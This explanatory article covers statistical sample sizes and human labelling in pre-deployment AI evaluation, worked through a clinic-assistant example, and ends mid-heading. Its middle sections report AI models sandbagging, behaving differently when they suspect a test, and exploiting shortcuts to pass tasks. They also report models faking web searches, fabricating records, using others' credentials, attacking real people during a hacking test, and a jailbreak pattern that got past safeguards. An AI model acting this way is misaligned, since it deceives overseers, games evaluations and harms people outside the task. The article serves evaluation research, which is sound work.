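# Sample size and human labelling in the evaluation of AI systems before deployment

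## What is measured when an AI system is tested before release?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a planned test that a developer runs on an AI system to help decide whether and how to release it. Sometimes an outside reviewer (a person or body the developer does not control) also runs tests or checks the developer's. The tester gives the system a limited number of questions, tasks or scenarios, judges the outputs, and reports a number, usually the share that were correct or the share that were harmful. That share describes a few hundred or a few thousand outputs, but the people deciding about release want to know about millions of outputs that don't exist yet, so they need statistics to generalize from the tested outputs.

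Imagine a clinic that wants an AI assistant to answer its patients' questions. The clinic requires that fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers be harmful. To check this, the developer gives the assistant 300 prompts, once each, and has a second language model read the answers. The second model flags 3 of them as harmful. Should the clinic release the assistant?

### Four kinds of test

It helps to know what kind of test this is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guidance document from a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates several kinds that people easily run together:

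- A capability test measures what a system can do, such as whether the assistant can work out a safe dose of paracetamol from a child's weight.
- A propensity test measures what a system tends to do, such as how often the assistant tells someone with chest pain to wait until Monday.
- A safeguard test measures how well a system's protections hold when someone attacks them, for instance by posing as a nurse to get a lethal dose.
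- An uplift study measures what people can do with the system compared with what they manage without it, for example whether patients with the assistant choose the right level of care more often than patients with a search engine.

The clinic's 300 prompts make up a propensity test. An assistant could do well on it and still give way to the fake nurse.

### From a claim to a number

An evaluation should start from a claim that could turn out to be false. Here the claim is that the assistant gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of patients' questions. "Harmful" needs a definition clear enough that two people labelling the same answers separately would mostly agree. A wrong dose clearly counts. A vague answer that leads a patient to put off an appointment might also count, as might a refusal to answer. The same 300 answers could contain 3 failures or 30, depending on the definition.

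The next step is to define the population of uses, which is whatever the 1% is a percentage of. For the clinic, this might be every question that patients will type in the first year. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that is never fully seen. Anthropic's summary of that paper for a wider audience, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this set the "question universe". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another draw would have produced other questions. The clinic needs the generalized figure because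 its patients will ask questions that aren't among the 300 prompts.

Testers can't sample real users' inputs before release because those inputs don't exist yet. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, advise building test data that mimic the inputs expected from actual users. They add that if scores are high but users are unhappy, the test data probably don't represent real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is much more ambitious. It simulates deployment with about 700,000 samples and tests hypotheses that the researchers fixed in advance. The clinic might start with old emails and phone notes, if privacy rules allow it.

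The tester draws test items from this population. Each item is one question, task or scenario. Ideally the draw is random, because the usual calculations of uncertainty assume that it is. In practice testers often take items from public benchmarks, pay experts to write them, or have a language model generate them. The items also need to be new to the system, because a model that saw the questions in training may score higher than it would on unseen ones. A similar problem arises if the developer reads the assistant's failures on the 300 prompts, rewrites its instructions, and reports the score on the same 300. That score overstates how well the assistant would do on new prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists reusing items in this way among the most common and consequential mistakes in getting the best performance out of a model, and tells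 evaluators to use separate items for tuning and for the final result.

The tester then runs the system on the test items. Each run on one item is a trial, and an item can have many trials because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Setting the model's randomness control ("temperature") to zero doesn't fully remove this variation, since the way a provider batches requests can also change the output. The clinic's test has 300 items with one trial each. The tester should record the model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. If the released assistant differs in any of these, the 300 answers came from a somewhat different system.

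Someone now has to label the outputs. A label is a judgement of one output, such as "harmful" or "harmless", and a rater is a person who gives labels. An AI judge is a language model that labels outputs in place of a rater, normally using a rubric, which is a written set of scoring criteria. To check the judge, the tester needs reference labels, which are treated as the truth and are usually made by humans under a fixed procedure. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) describes an evaluation procedure for high-stakes settings and applies it to AI tools in criminal justice. The procedure records the judge's scores and the human scores separately and reports the gap between them, so that scarce experts can spend their time where the gap is large. The paper also recommends using a judge from a different model family than the system under test, because models tend to favour outputs from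 their own family. In the clinic's case, no human has labelled any outputs yet, and all 3 flags come from one AI judge.

Only now is there a number to compute. The failure rate is the share of outputs, in the stated population of uses, that count as failures. Nobody observes it directly. The clinic has an estimate of it, 3 out of 300 or 1%, and a fresh draw of 300 prompts might well have produced 1 flag or 5. To express this, testers report a confidence interval: a range that they calculate from the sample by a method which, over many repetitions, would cover the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. (The 95% describes the method. It isn't the probability that this particular range is right.)

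Miller uses a made-up example to show why the interval matters. Two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", take three tests. Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points on coding and 2.7 on multilingual maths, while Galleon wins by 2.5 on a 5,000-question maths test. Although Dreadnought has more wins and larger margins, only Galleon's lead stands out from chance, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points. The interval for coding runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon, and the multilingual interval also includes zero.

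Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference is real. By convention, researchers call a study underpowered if its power is below 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two chatbots, where 65% of all people prefer the second one. If researchers ask 100 people, they have a better than 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If they ask 25, the chance is about 30%, so most studies of that size would miss the preference. The small studies that do find it tend to exaggerate it, because with 25 people only a lopsided sample reaches significance.

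### Two ways to decide wrongly

The clinic can mistakenly release an assistant that is too harmful or hold back one that is safe enough. The second mistake is also bad for patients, who keep waiting on the phone or ask a search engine instead.

For a fixed number of prompts, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Suppose that the prompts are independent random draws and that every label is correct, which is generous. Consider one assistant whose true failure rate is 2%, double the limit, and another whose true rate is 0.5%, half the limit. A short binomial calculation gives the chance of each mistake under three possible rules:

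| Rule for 300 prompts | Chance of releasing the 2% assistant | Chance of holding back the 0.5% assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Release with 3 flags or fewer | 15% | 7% |
| Release with 2 flags or fewer | 6% | 19% |
| Release only with no flags | 0.2% | 78% |

Under the strictest rule, the bad assistant almost never passes, but the good one fails more than three times out of four. Testing with more prompts makes both errors less likely. With 3,000 prompts and a rule of "fewer than 30 flags", the chance of each falls below one in a thousand.

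Statisticians call the two kinds of mistake Type I and Type II errors, and which is which depends on the starting assumption. If the clinic presumes that the assistant is unsafe until the data show otherwise, a tiny test can't clear it. Under the opposite assumption, a tiny test will nearly always clear it, because a study with little power rarely finds a problem even if there is one, and a developer in a hurry would have a reason to test less.

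The team should also set the rule before it has the results. Otherwise, a team that sees 3 flags might decide then that 3 is acceptable. Researchers in many fields guard against this with preregistration, writing down their objectives and method before collecting any data. Komarla and Szymanski require a system to meet a minimum on every quality dimension as well as on average, since a good average can hide a failure on one of them. For example, an assistant that is polite but gives unreliable doses would not pass. They leave the actual minimums to the team that deploys the system, and they consider stopping without a release a legitimate outcome.

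### How error bars came to AI testing

These statistical methods are not new, but AI researchers were slow to adopt them. In 2020 Card and colleagues reviewed published work in language processing and found that many tests were too small for the differences that researchers claimed. On GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks, the problem was worst in the three smallest test sets. One of them has 1,725 pairs of sentences, and the system must decide whether the sentences in each pair mean the same thing. Papers that announced a new record on it reported an average gain of 0.63 percentage points, but the test could reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 points or more. Studies with human raters had the same problem. The most common design, with 3 raters and 100 items, could detect only quite large differences between systems. Four years later Miller, a researcher at Anthropic,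 applied error bars and power analysis to the testing of large language models, and estimated that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions to be much use for comparing models.

These ideas reached official guidance in 2026. NIST published a draft on running automated tests in January, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and its report on statistical models in February. The international network published its guidance in July, and in August NIST released a draft method for designing custom assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Practice seems to lag behind. Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci* that the dominant habit is still to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the model with the higher figure better. He reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about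 14,000 questions, and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

### What the clinic doesn't know yet

The clinic's 3 flags in 300 come to exactly 1%, and the claim was "fewer than 1%". It would be a mistake to stop there and reject the assistant, and also a mistake to shrug and release it, because a lot is still open:

- How high could the true failure rate be, given 3 flags in 300? How many prompts would it take to show that it is below 1%?
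- Were the 3 flagged answers really harmful, and did the AI judge miss any harmful ones among the other 297?
- Who should check the judge's work, how many answers should they read, and what happens when two doctors disagree?
- Would the assistant fail on the same 3 prompts if the developer ran the test again?
- If 40 of the prompts are about the same drug, do they count as 40 pieces of evidence?
- Do the prompts resemble what patients will actually ask, and does the assistant answer patients the way it answers a tester?
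- How bad were the 3 answers? A harm that kills someone once in 50,000 conversations probably wouldn't show up in 300 prompts at all.
- What do patients do after they read an answer?
- Does any law or standard require a bigger test, and how much of this could an outside reviewer check in a couple of weeks?
- If the clinic can't afford a bigger test, could it release the assistant to a few patients first?

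## What can a good test result establish, and what can no sample size fix?

If the clinic tested 10,000 prompts instead of 300, it would no longer have to wonder whether its 3 flags could as easily have been 1 or 5. A second draw of 10,000 would give nearly the same failure rate as the first, but both rates could be wrong in the same way.

The error in an estimate has two parts, sampling error and bias. Sampling error comes from chance in which prompts are drawn, and it halves when the number of prompts quadruples. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average result a method would give over endless repetitions. It comes from how the tester chose the prompts, ran the system or labelled the answers, for example with a judge that misses harmful answers. Adding more prompts of the same kind does not change the bias.

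### 10,000 prompts can be worse than 300

Suppose 80% of the clinic's patients ask simple questions about one symptom or one medicine, and the assistant gives harmful answers to 0.5% of these. The other 20% send long, muddled messages about several medicines, and the assistant gives harmful answers to 8% of these. Its true failure rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%, double the clinic's limit.

Two teams test this assistant. One draws 300 messages at random from what patients really ask. The other writes 10,000 prompts, all of them simple, because simple prompts are easy to write by the thousand. To compare the two, statisticians use the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over many repetitions of the test:

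mean squared error = variance + bias²

Each error equals (estimate − average estimate) + (average estimate − truth). Squaring and averaging the first part gives the variance, which is the sampling error. Squaring the second part gives the squared bias. The cross term drops out because the first part averages zero, so the mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias.

| | 300 representative prompts | 10,000 simple prompts |
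|---|---|---|
| Average result | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Variance (squared percentage points) | 0.65 | 0.005 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 2.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.65 | 2.255 |
| Typical error (square root) | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

The larger test has less than a hundredth of the variance, but its estimate is further from the true rate. It also looks much more convincing, because its 95% interval would typically run from about 0.4% to 0.6%. The clinic would therefore release an assistant with a true rate of 2% practically every time. With 300 representative prompts and a limit of 3 flags, it would release that assistant 15% of the time.

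A large, slightly unrepresentative test can still be more accurate than a small, representative one. In this example, the 10,000 prompts would give the better estimate if their bias were below about 0.8 points. But the usual confidence interval reflects only the variance, so the second team can't tell from its own results how large the bias is. It also can't correct the bias by weighting, because its test included no muddled messages. If the team had included some, and knew how common they are among patients, it could have weighted its results to match.

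### From the test questions to the patients

The size of the uncertainty also depends on whether the clinic wants to know the system's accuracy on its 300 prompts alone (which NIST's report AI 800-3 calls benchmark accuracy) or on similar prompts as well (generalized accuracy).

If the assistant answered each of the 300 prompts a thousand times, the team would know its failure rate on those prompts almost exactly. The interval for generalized accuracy would still be much wider, because all the answers would come from the same sample of 300 prompts.

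This can change a comparison. NIST analysed the results of 22 leading language models on three public tests, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could truthfully say that one model did better on these questions without having good evidence that it is better at questions of this kind. A common shortcut divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. That gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. (Repeated trials, or a mixed model that separates variation between questions from variation between runs, can make the generalized estimate more precise.)

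Even generalized accuracy only covers questions like those in the test. If the clinic's staff wrote all 300 prompts in tidy sentences, the result applies to other prompts such staff might have written, but not to what a worried parent might type with one thumb at 3 a.m. Testers also can't easily tell which questions will be hard for a model by reading them. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty assigned by the question writers and the difficulty for the 22 models. The chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, so a version of the test with more chemistry would probably have produced lower scores.

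Tests that use real messages predict behaviour after release better, but still imperfectly. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. After release, they compared their forecasts with what happened. Where a type of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests made of prompts that earlier models had handled badly did so in 7 of 13.

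One forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong, though. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attributed the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. Simulating more conversations in the same environment would have made the forecast more precise without correcting that error. Across all 20 categories, the study also found no evidence that its GPT-5.4 forecasts were better than a naive guess that nothing would change.

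### What one failure proves

Suppose a pharmacist confirms that one of the 3 flagged answers recommended a dangerous dose. The clinic now knows that this assistant, set up this way, can recommend a dangerous dose, and no number of good answers will change that. The 297 passes are weaker evidence. They put an upper bound on how often the assistant is likely to fail on prompts like these under the test conditions. More passes lower that bound, but never to zero.

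Testers can't work out how common a failure is just from finding it, especially if they went looking for it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents, which are AI systems with a large computing budget that keep changing a task to find ways a model might misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job, and fabricating records to replace lost ones without telling the user. The findings prove that these behaviours exist but can't show how common they are, because the auditors picked the conditions to produce them.

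*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The paper follows up an incident from July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated versions of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. If a flagged answer came from a prompt that looked artificial, the clinic has good reason to doubt the 1% but little reason to ignore the dangerous dose.

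A capability test can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. A model that fails to break into a test network, for example, might have succeeded with better tools. Successes count only if they are genuine. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which the model at first seemed able to do tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

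### Tests that don't try hard enough

Elicitation means drawing out what a system can do, and weak elicitation biases a capability score downwards. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to attack. When it raised the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends reporting a score as a lower bound when performance is still rising in this way. Running ten times as many attempts at 10 million tokens each would have given a very precise measure of performance on that budget, but it would not have shown how much better the model does with a larger one.

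Besides budget, evaluators must choose a harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it retry after mistakes. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness preserved the relevant parts of earlier work as the session grew longer. AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated user could.

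Safeguard tests have the same weakness. AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's protections across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built a harness that kept applying the pattern as a conversation went on. A tester who tried only simple prompts could have got a much more reassuring result.

The clinic's 300 prompts are all single messages, but some patients will argue. An assistant that rightly refuses a double dose at first might give in on the patient's sixth message. A test with 30,000 single messages wouldn't show this, because it would contain no sixth messages.

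### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in deployment.

Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on both versions of one question set and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of the sandbagging samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the counterfactual versions. The result is therefore consistent with both a model that doesn't sandbag and one that refrains only when it suspects that someone is checking. Running more samples of the same scenario wouldn't distinguish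 between them.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and then carry on as normal, so the 96% doesn't show how far off the results are. Anthropic has tried to get closer to this by examining the model's internal states. According to the company's report on Mythos 5.2, cited in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for earlier models. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of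 whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The true share may also be higher, because Anthropic has warned that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

Models may behave better when they know someone is watching, and one small experiment is consistent with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task with a tempting way to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

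A larger study found the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models respect warnings when acting as agents, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

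Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference to their scores. Explaining the test's purpose did make a significant difference, with correct and incorrect explanations moving scores in opposite directions. The success rate was 61.3% in runs where the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% in runs where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The match between test cases and real cases was approximate, and six models is a small number, but the experiment with the explanations makes it hard to attribute the whole gap between test and real cases to poor matching.

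So the bias can be in either direction, and the clinic can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. These studies also looked at agents doing computer tasks, which are very different from questions about paracetamol.

More realistic tests should help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an AI detector identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This is another reason for the clinic to test with old patient messages, including their typos. But OpenAI warns that an environment that looks real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

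### Changes after release

Even a perfect test result applies only to the system and its users at the time of the test. In the example above, 20% of patients sent muddled messages about several medicines. If the clinic then promotes the assistant to older patients and that share rises to 40%, the failure rate goes from 2% to 3.5% without any change to the assistant.

Such drift seems normal. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tracked misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT over time and found that the median variation during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during deployments, so changes in users can't explain all of the variation.

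The system itself also changes. AISI describes an outside evaluation as a snapshot, and considered the science too young for such an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. The institute suggests testing again after significant updates, such as a new web search tool or extra training for a specific field, and when outsiders discover new ways around the safeguards. Sampling is especially limited in that last case, because a tester can draw a random sample only from attacks that are already known.

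### Why evaluators still trust the results, up to a point

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings that weren't tested.

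Mallen doesn't conclude that testing is useless, and thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, finds it hard to say at any given moment whether the tests are sufficient, but counts their results among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety.

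The evidence partly supports Stosz. All six models in the OpenAI study did worse in the test than in real use, but OpenAI notes that those with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A biased test can still rank systems correctly, because a bias that affects two systems equally cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

Being tested doesn't always affect two versions of a model equally. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 points less often than Fable 5.1 without the added line and 46 points less often with it. The clinic can trust its 300 prompts more for choosing between two versions of its assistant than for the 1% itself, as long as both versions respond to being tested in much the same way.

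## How many test cases does it take to estimate a failure rate or compare two versions?

Suppose the clinic has dealt with bias as well as it can, so that its prompts are a random draw from real patient messages, every label is correct, and no two prompts are related. The remaining error comes from chance, and the clinic can calculate how many prompts it needs to reduce that error to an acceptable level.

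### The usual formula

If a tester checks n outputs from a system whose true rate is p, the result will typically miss the truth by about √(p(1−p)/n). Statisticians call this the standard error. When n is large, about 95% of results land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. A tester who wants a margin of error e therefore sets e = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) and solves for n:

n = z²p(1−p)/e²

Rudd and colleagues give the example of a system that they expect to score 80%, with a margin of 5 points either way. At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), that takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 test cases. A margin of 2.5 points takes four times as many, about 983. A tester who doesn't know what score to expect can use 50%, which gives the largest answer (385 cases for a 5-point margin). The same 246 cases are enough whether the system will serve ten thousand patients or ten million.

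### Why it fails for small tests and rare failures

With 3 flags in 300, the same formula gives the clinic a 95% interval from −0.1% to 2.1%. The lower limit is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative. With no flags, the standard error would be zero and the interval would contain only 0%, wrongly implying certainty that the assistant never fails.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The curve fits badly when there are few items or the rate is near 0 or 1. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained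 it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's own results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

The usual 95% interval is less reliable when failures are rare. If the assistant's true failure rate is 1% and the clinic repeats its 300-prompt test many times, the interval will contain the true rate only about 80% of the time. About a fifth of the tests will produce 0 or 1 flags, and their intervals will lie entirely below 1%.

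There are three common replacements, all available in standard software:

- The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval asks which true rates fit the result. Its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer flags would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would have only a 2.5% chance.
- The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve, but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it can't collapse to zero.
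- The Bayesian interval starts from a prior belief, usually that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and updates it with the data. For the clinic the updated belief is a Beta(4, 298) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

| Method | 3 flags in 300 | 30 flags in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0.64% to 1.36% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0.68% to 1.42% |
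| Wilson | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0.70% to 1.42% |
| Bayesian | 0.4% to 2.9% | 0.70% to 1.42% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson and Bayesian intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a safety limit, however, missing the true failure rate is a worse error than reporting too wide an interval, so the Clopper-Pearson guarantee of at least 95% coverage is arguably worth the extra width.

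The clinic's interval includes the 1% limit under all of these methods, so we can't tell from its 300 prompts whether the assistant meets the limit. Only the upper bound matters for the release decision, and at one-sided 95% confidence it is about 2.6%.

### How many prompts would settle the 1%?

That depends on how good the assistant really is. Suppose the clinic will release it only if the upper bound is below 1%, and wants a good assistant to have at least an 80% chance of passing. Binomial calculations then give:

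| True failure rate | Prompts | Most flags allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 630 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.5% | 1,940 | 12 | 82% |
| 0.8% | about 14,200 | 122 | 80% |

An assistant that is only slightly better than the limit takes an enormous test to clear. It may be cheaper to improve the assistant than to prove that 0.8% is less than 1%. (A test that allows no flags at all can be smaller, but good systems often fail it.)

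### Comparing two versions

Say that 80% of the current version's answers are good, and the developer hopes that a new version will reach 85%. If each version answers its own n prompts, the variances of the two results add up, so the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √((p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))/n)

The difference counts as statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 SE. If the true difference d were exactly 1.96 SE, half of all tests would miss it, because half of the results would fall below the true value. To have 80% power, d must be another 0.84 SE larger, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. Setting d = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE and solving for n gives:

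n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) / d²

For 80% against 85%, that is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05², or about 900 prompts for each version.

The developer can do much better by giving both versions the same prompts. A muddled message about five medicines is hard for either version, and in a prompt-by-prompt comparison that shared difficulty cancels out. What matters now is c, the share of prompts on which the outcome changes from good to bad or from bad to good:

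n = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²

If 10% of prompts change outcome, the answer is about 310 prompts, which both versions answer.

The matching significance test, McNemar's test, uses only the prompts on which one version did well and the other did badly, because the rest don't show which version is better. In a test of 310 prompts, about 31 would change outcome, perhaps 23 for the better and 8 for the worse. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 8 would occur only about 1.1% of the time, so the developer can conclude that the new version is better.

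In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that testing both models on the same items, rather than on separate samples, cut the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. According to the paper, it is easy to miscalculate this number. Several popular calculators give the number of items per version for separate samples, and multiplying that by one minus the correlation between the versions gives about half the correct number. In one example, the result is 515 items instead of 1,028.

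Even in a fairly large test, two versions may have different outcomes on only a few questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of choosing video frames for a model on 200 questions. The outcome changed on only 35 of them, 18 in one direction and 17 in the other. With that many changes, the test could reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 percentage points or more.

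Suppose a new version of the clinic's assistant fixes all 3 answers flagged as harmful and breaks nothing. If the two versions were equally good, 3 changes would still all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, as with three coin tosses. Under McNemar's test, a result can be significant at the 5% level only if at least 6 answers change, even when all the changes go in the same direction. If a new version halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% without causing any new failures, the clinic would need about 1,600 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it ran both versions on the same prompts, or about 4,700 per version if it used different prompts for each.

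### What small subsets of a benchmark can distinguish

Some developers save money by running only a small part of a large benchmark. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used stored results from hundreds of models to find how far apart two models' scores on a full benchmark must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time.

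With 10 random questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, two models had to be 20 points apart for the subset to rank them. The best method for picking informative questions reduced this gap to 3 points on MMLU and 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. With about 250 questions, subsets could rank models 2 points apart, and on most benchmarks random selection then did about as well as picking informative questions.

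The models a buyer is comparing are often closer than that. Among 32 models of similar size, 51% of pairs were within 5 points on MMLU-Pro, too close for any 25-question subset to rank reliably. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods couldn't reliably rank the 21% of pairs within 2 points.

The formula above gives 310 questions to detect a 5-point difference, but 250 can separate models 2 points apart under the weaker standard of proof that Yauney and colleagues use. They only require the better model to come out ahead 80% of the time, whereas a coin toss would pick it 50% of the time. Requiring a statistically significant lead takes about 11 times as many items. A small subset can be good enough for choosing which of two drafts to work on next, but it's much weaker evidence for a public claim that one is better.

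### "No significant difference" doesn't mean "equally good"

Now suppose the clinic wants to switch to a cheaper model. It runs both models on 310 prompts, and 31 outcomes change: 17 for the worse and 14 for the better. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.72, so the difference is not significant, but the 95% interval for the change in failure rate runs from 2.6 percentage points better to 4.5 points worse. The result is compatible with no loss or with a loss that patients would notice. Treating "not significant" as "equal" would also favour smaller tests, because they are less likely to detect a real difference.

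The clinic should run a non-inferiority test instead. It first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it would accept. It then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much unless the data show otherwise. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the usual rule: the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the worsening must be below the margin. The cheaper model passes with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2 points.

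That is why the clinic must choose the margin before it sees the results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something real, such as a service agreement, rather than a round number. The margin also has to suit the outcome. A margin of five percentage points might be tolerable for slightly unhelpful answers, but for harmful answers it would let the rate rise from 1% to 6%.

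If the two versions are truly equal, 80% power takes roughly 7.85 × c / margin² shared prompts, where c is the share of prompts whose outcome changes between versions. With 10% of outcomes changing and a margin of 2 points, that is about 1,960 prompts. If the cheaper model is actually 1 point worse, only 1 point of the margin is left, and the number rises to about 7,800. For harmful answers, with equal versions, 1% of outcomes changing and a margin of half a point, it is about 3,100.

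*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed versions of coding models solve nearly as many of 542 tasks as the top versions. Its margin is 3 percentage points, or about 16 tasks, which is less than the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion one (5.2 points). After correction for multiple tests, the compressed 3-billion model passed with a p-value below 0.001. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion models both had p-values of 0.051, just over the conventional 0.05 threshold, which leaves open whether compression harmed them.

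With enough test cases, even a trivial difference can also be statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) tests models on 900 matched puzzles in English and Korean and finds a statistically significant difference between the languages for four models. But none of the differences exceeds 4.8 points, which is well within the benchmark's margin of 10 points.

Margins can also add up. If each of five releases may be 2 points worse than the one before, the fifth could be 10 points worse than the original. The clinic can avoid this by comparing every release with the same fixed version.

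### What pushes the number up

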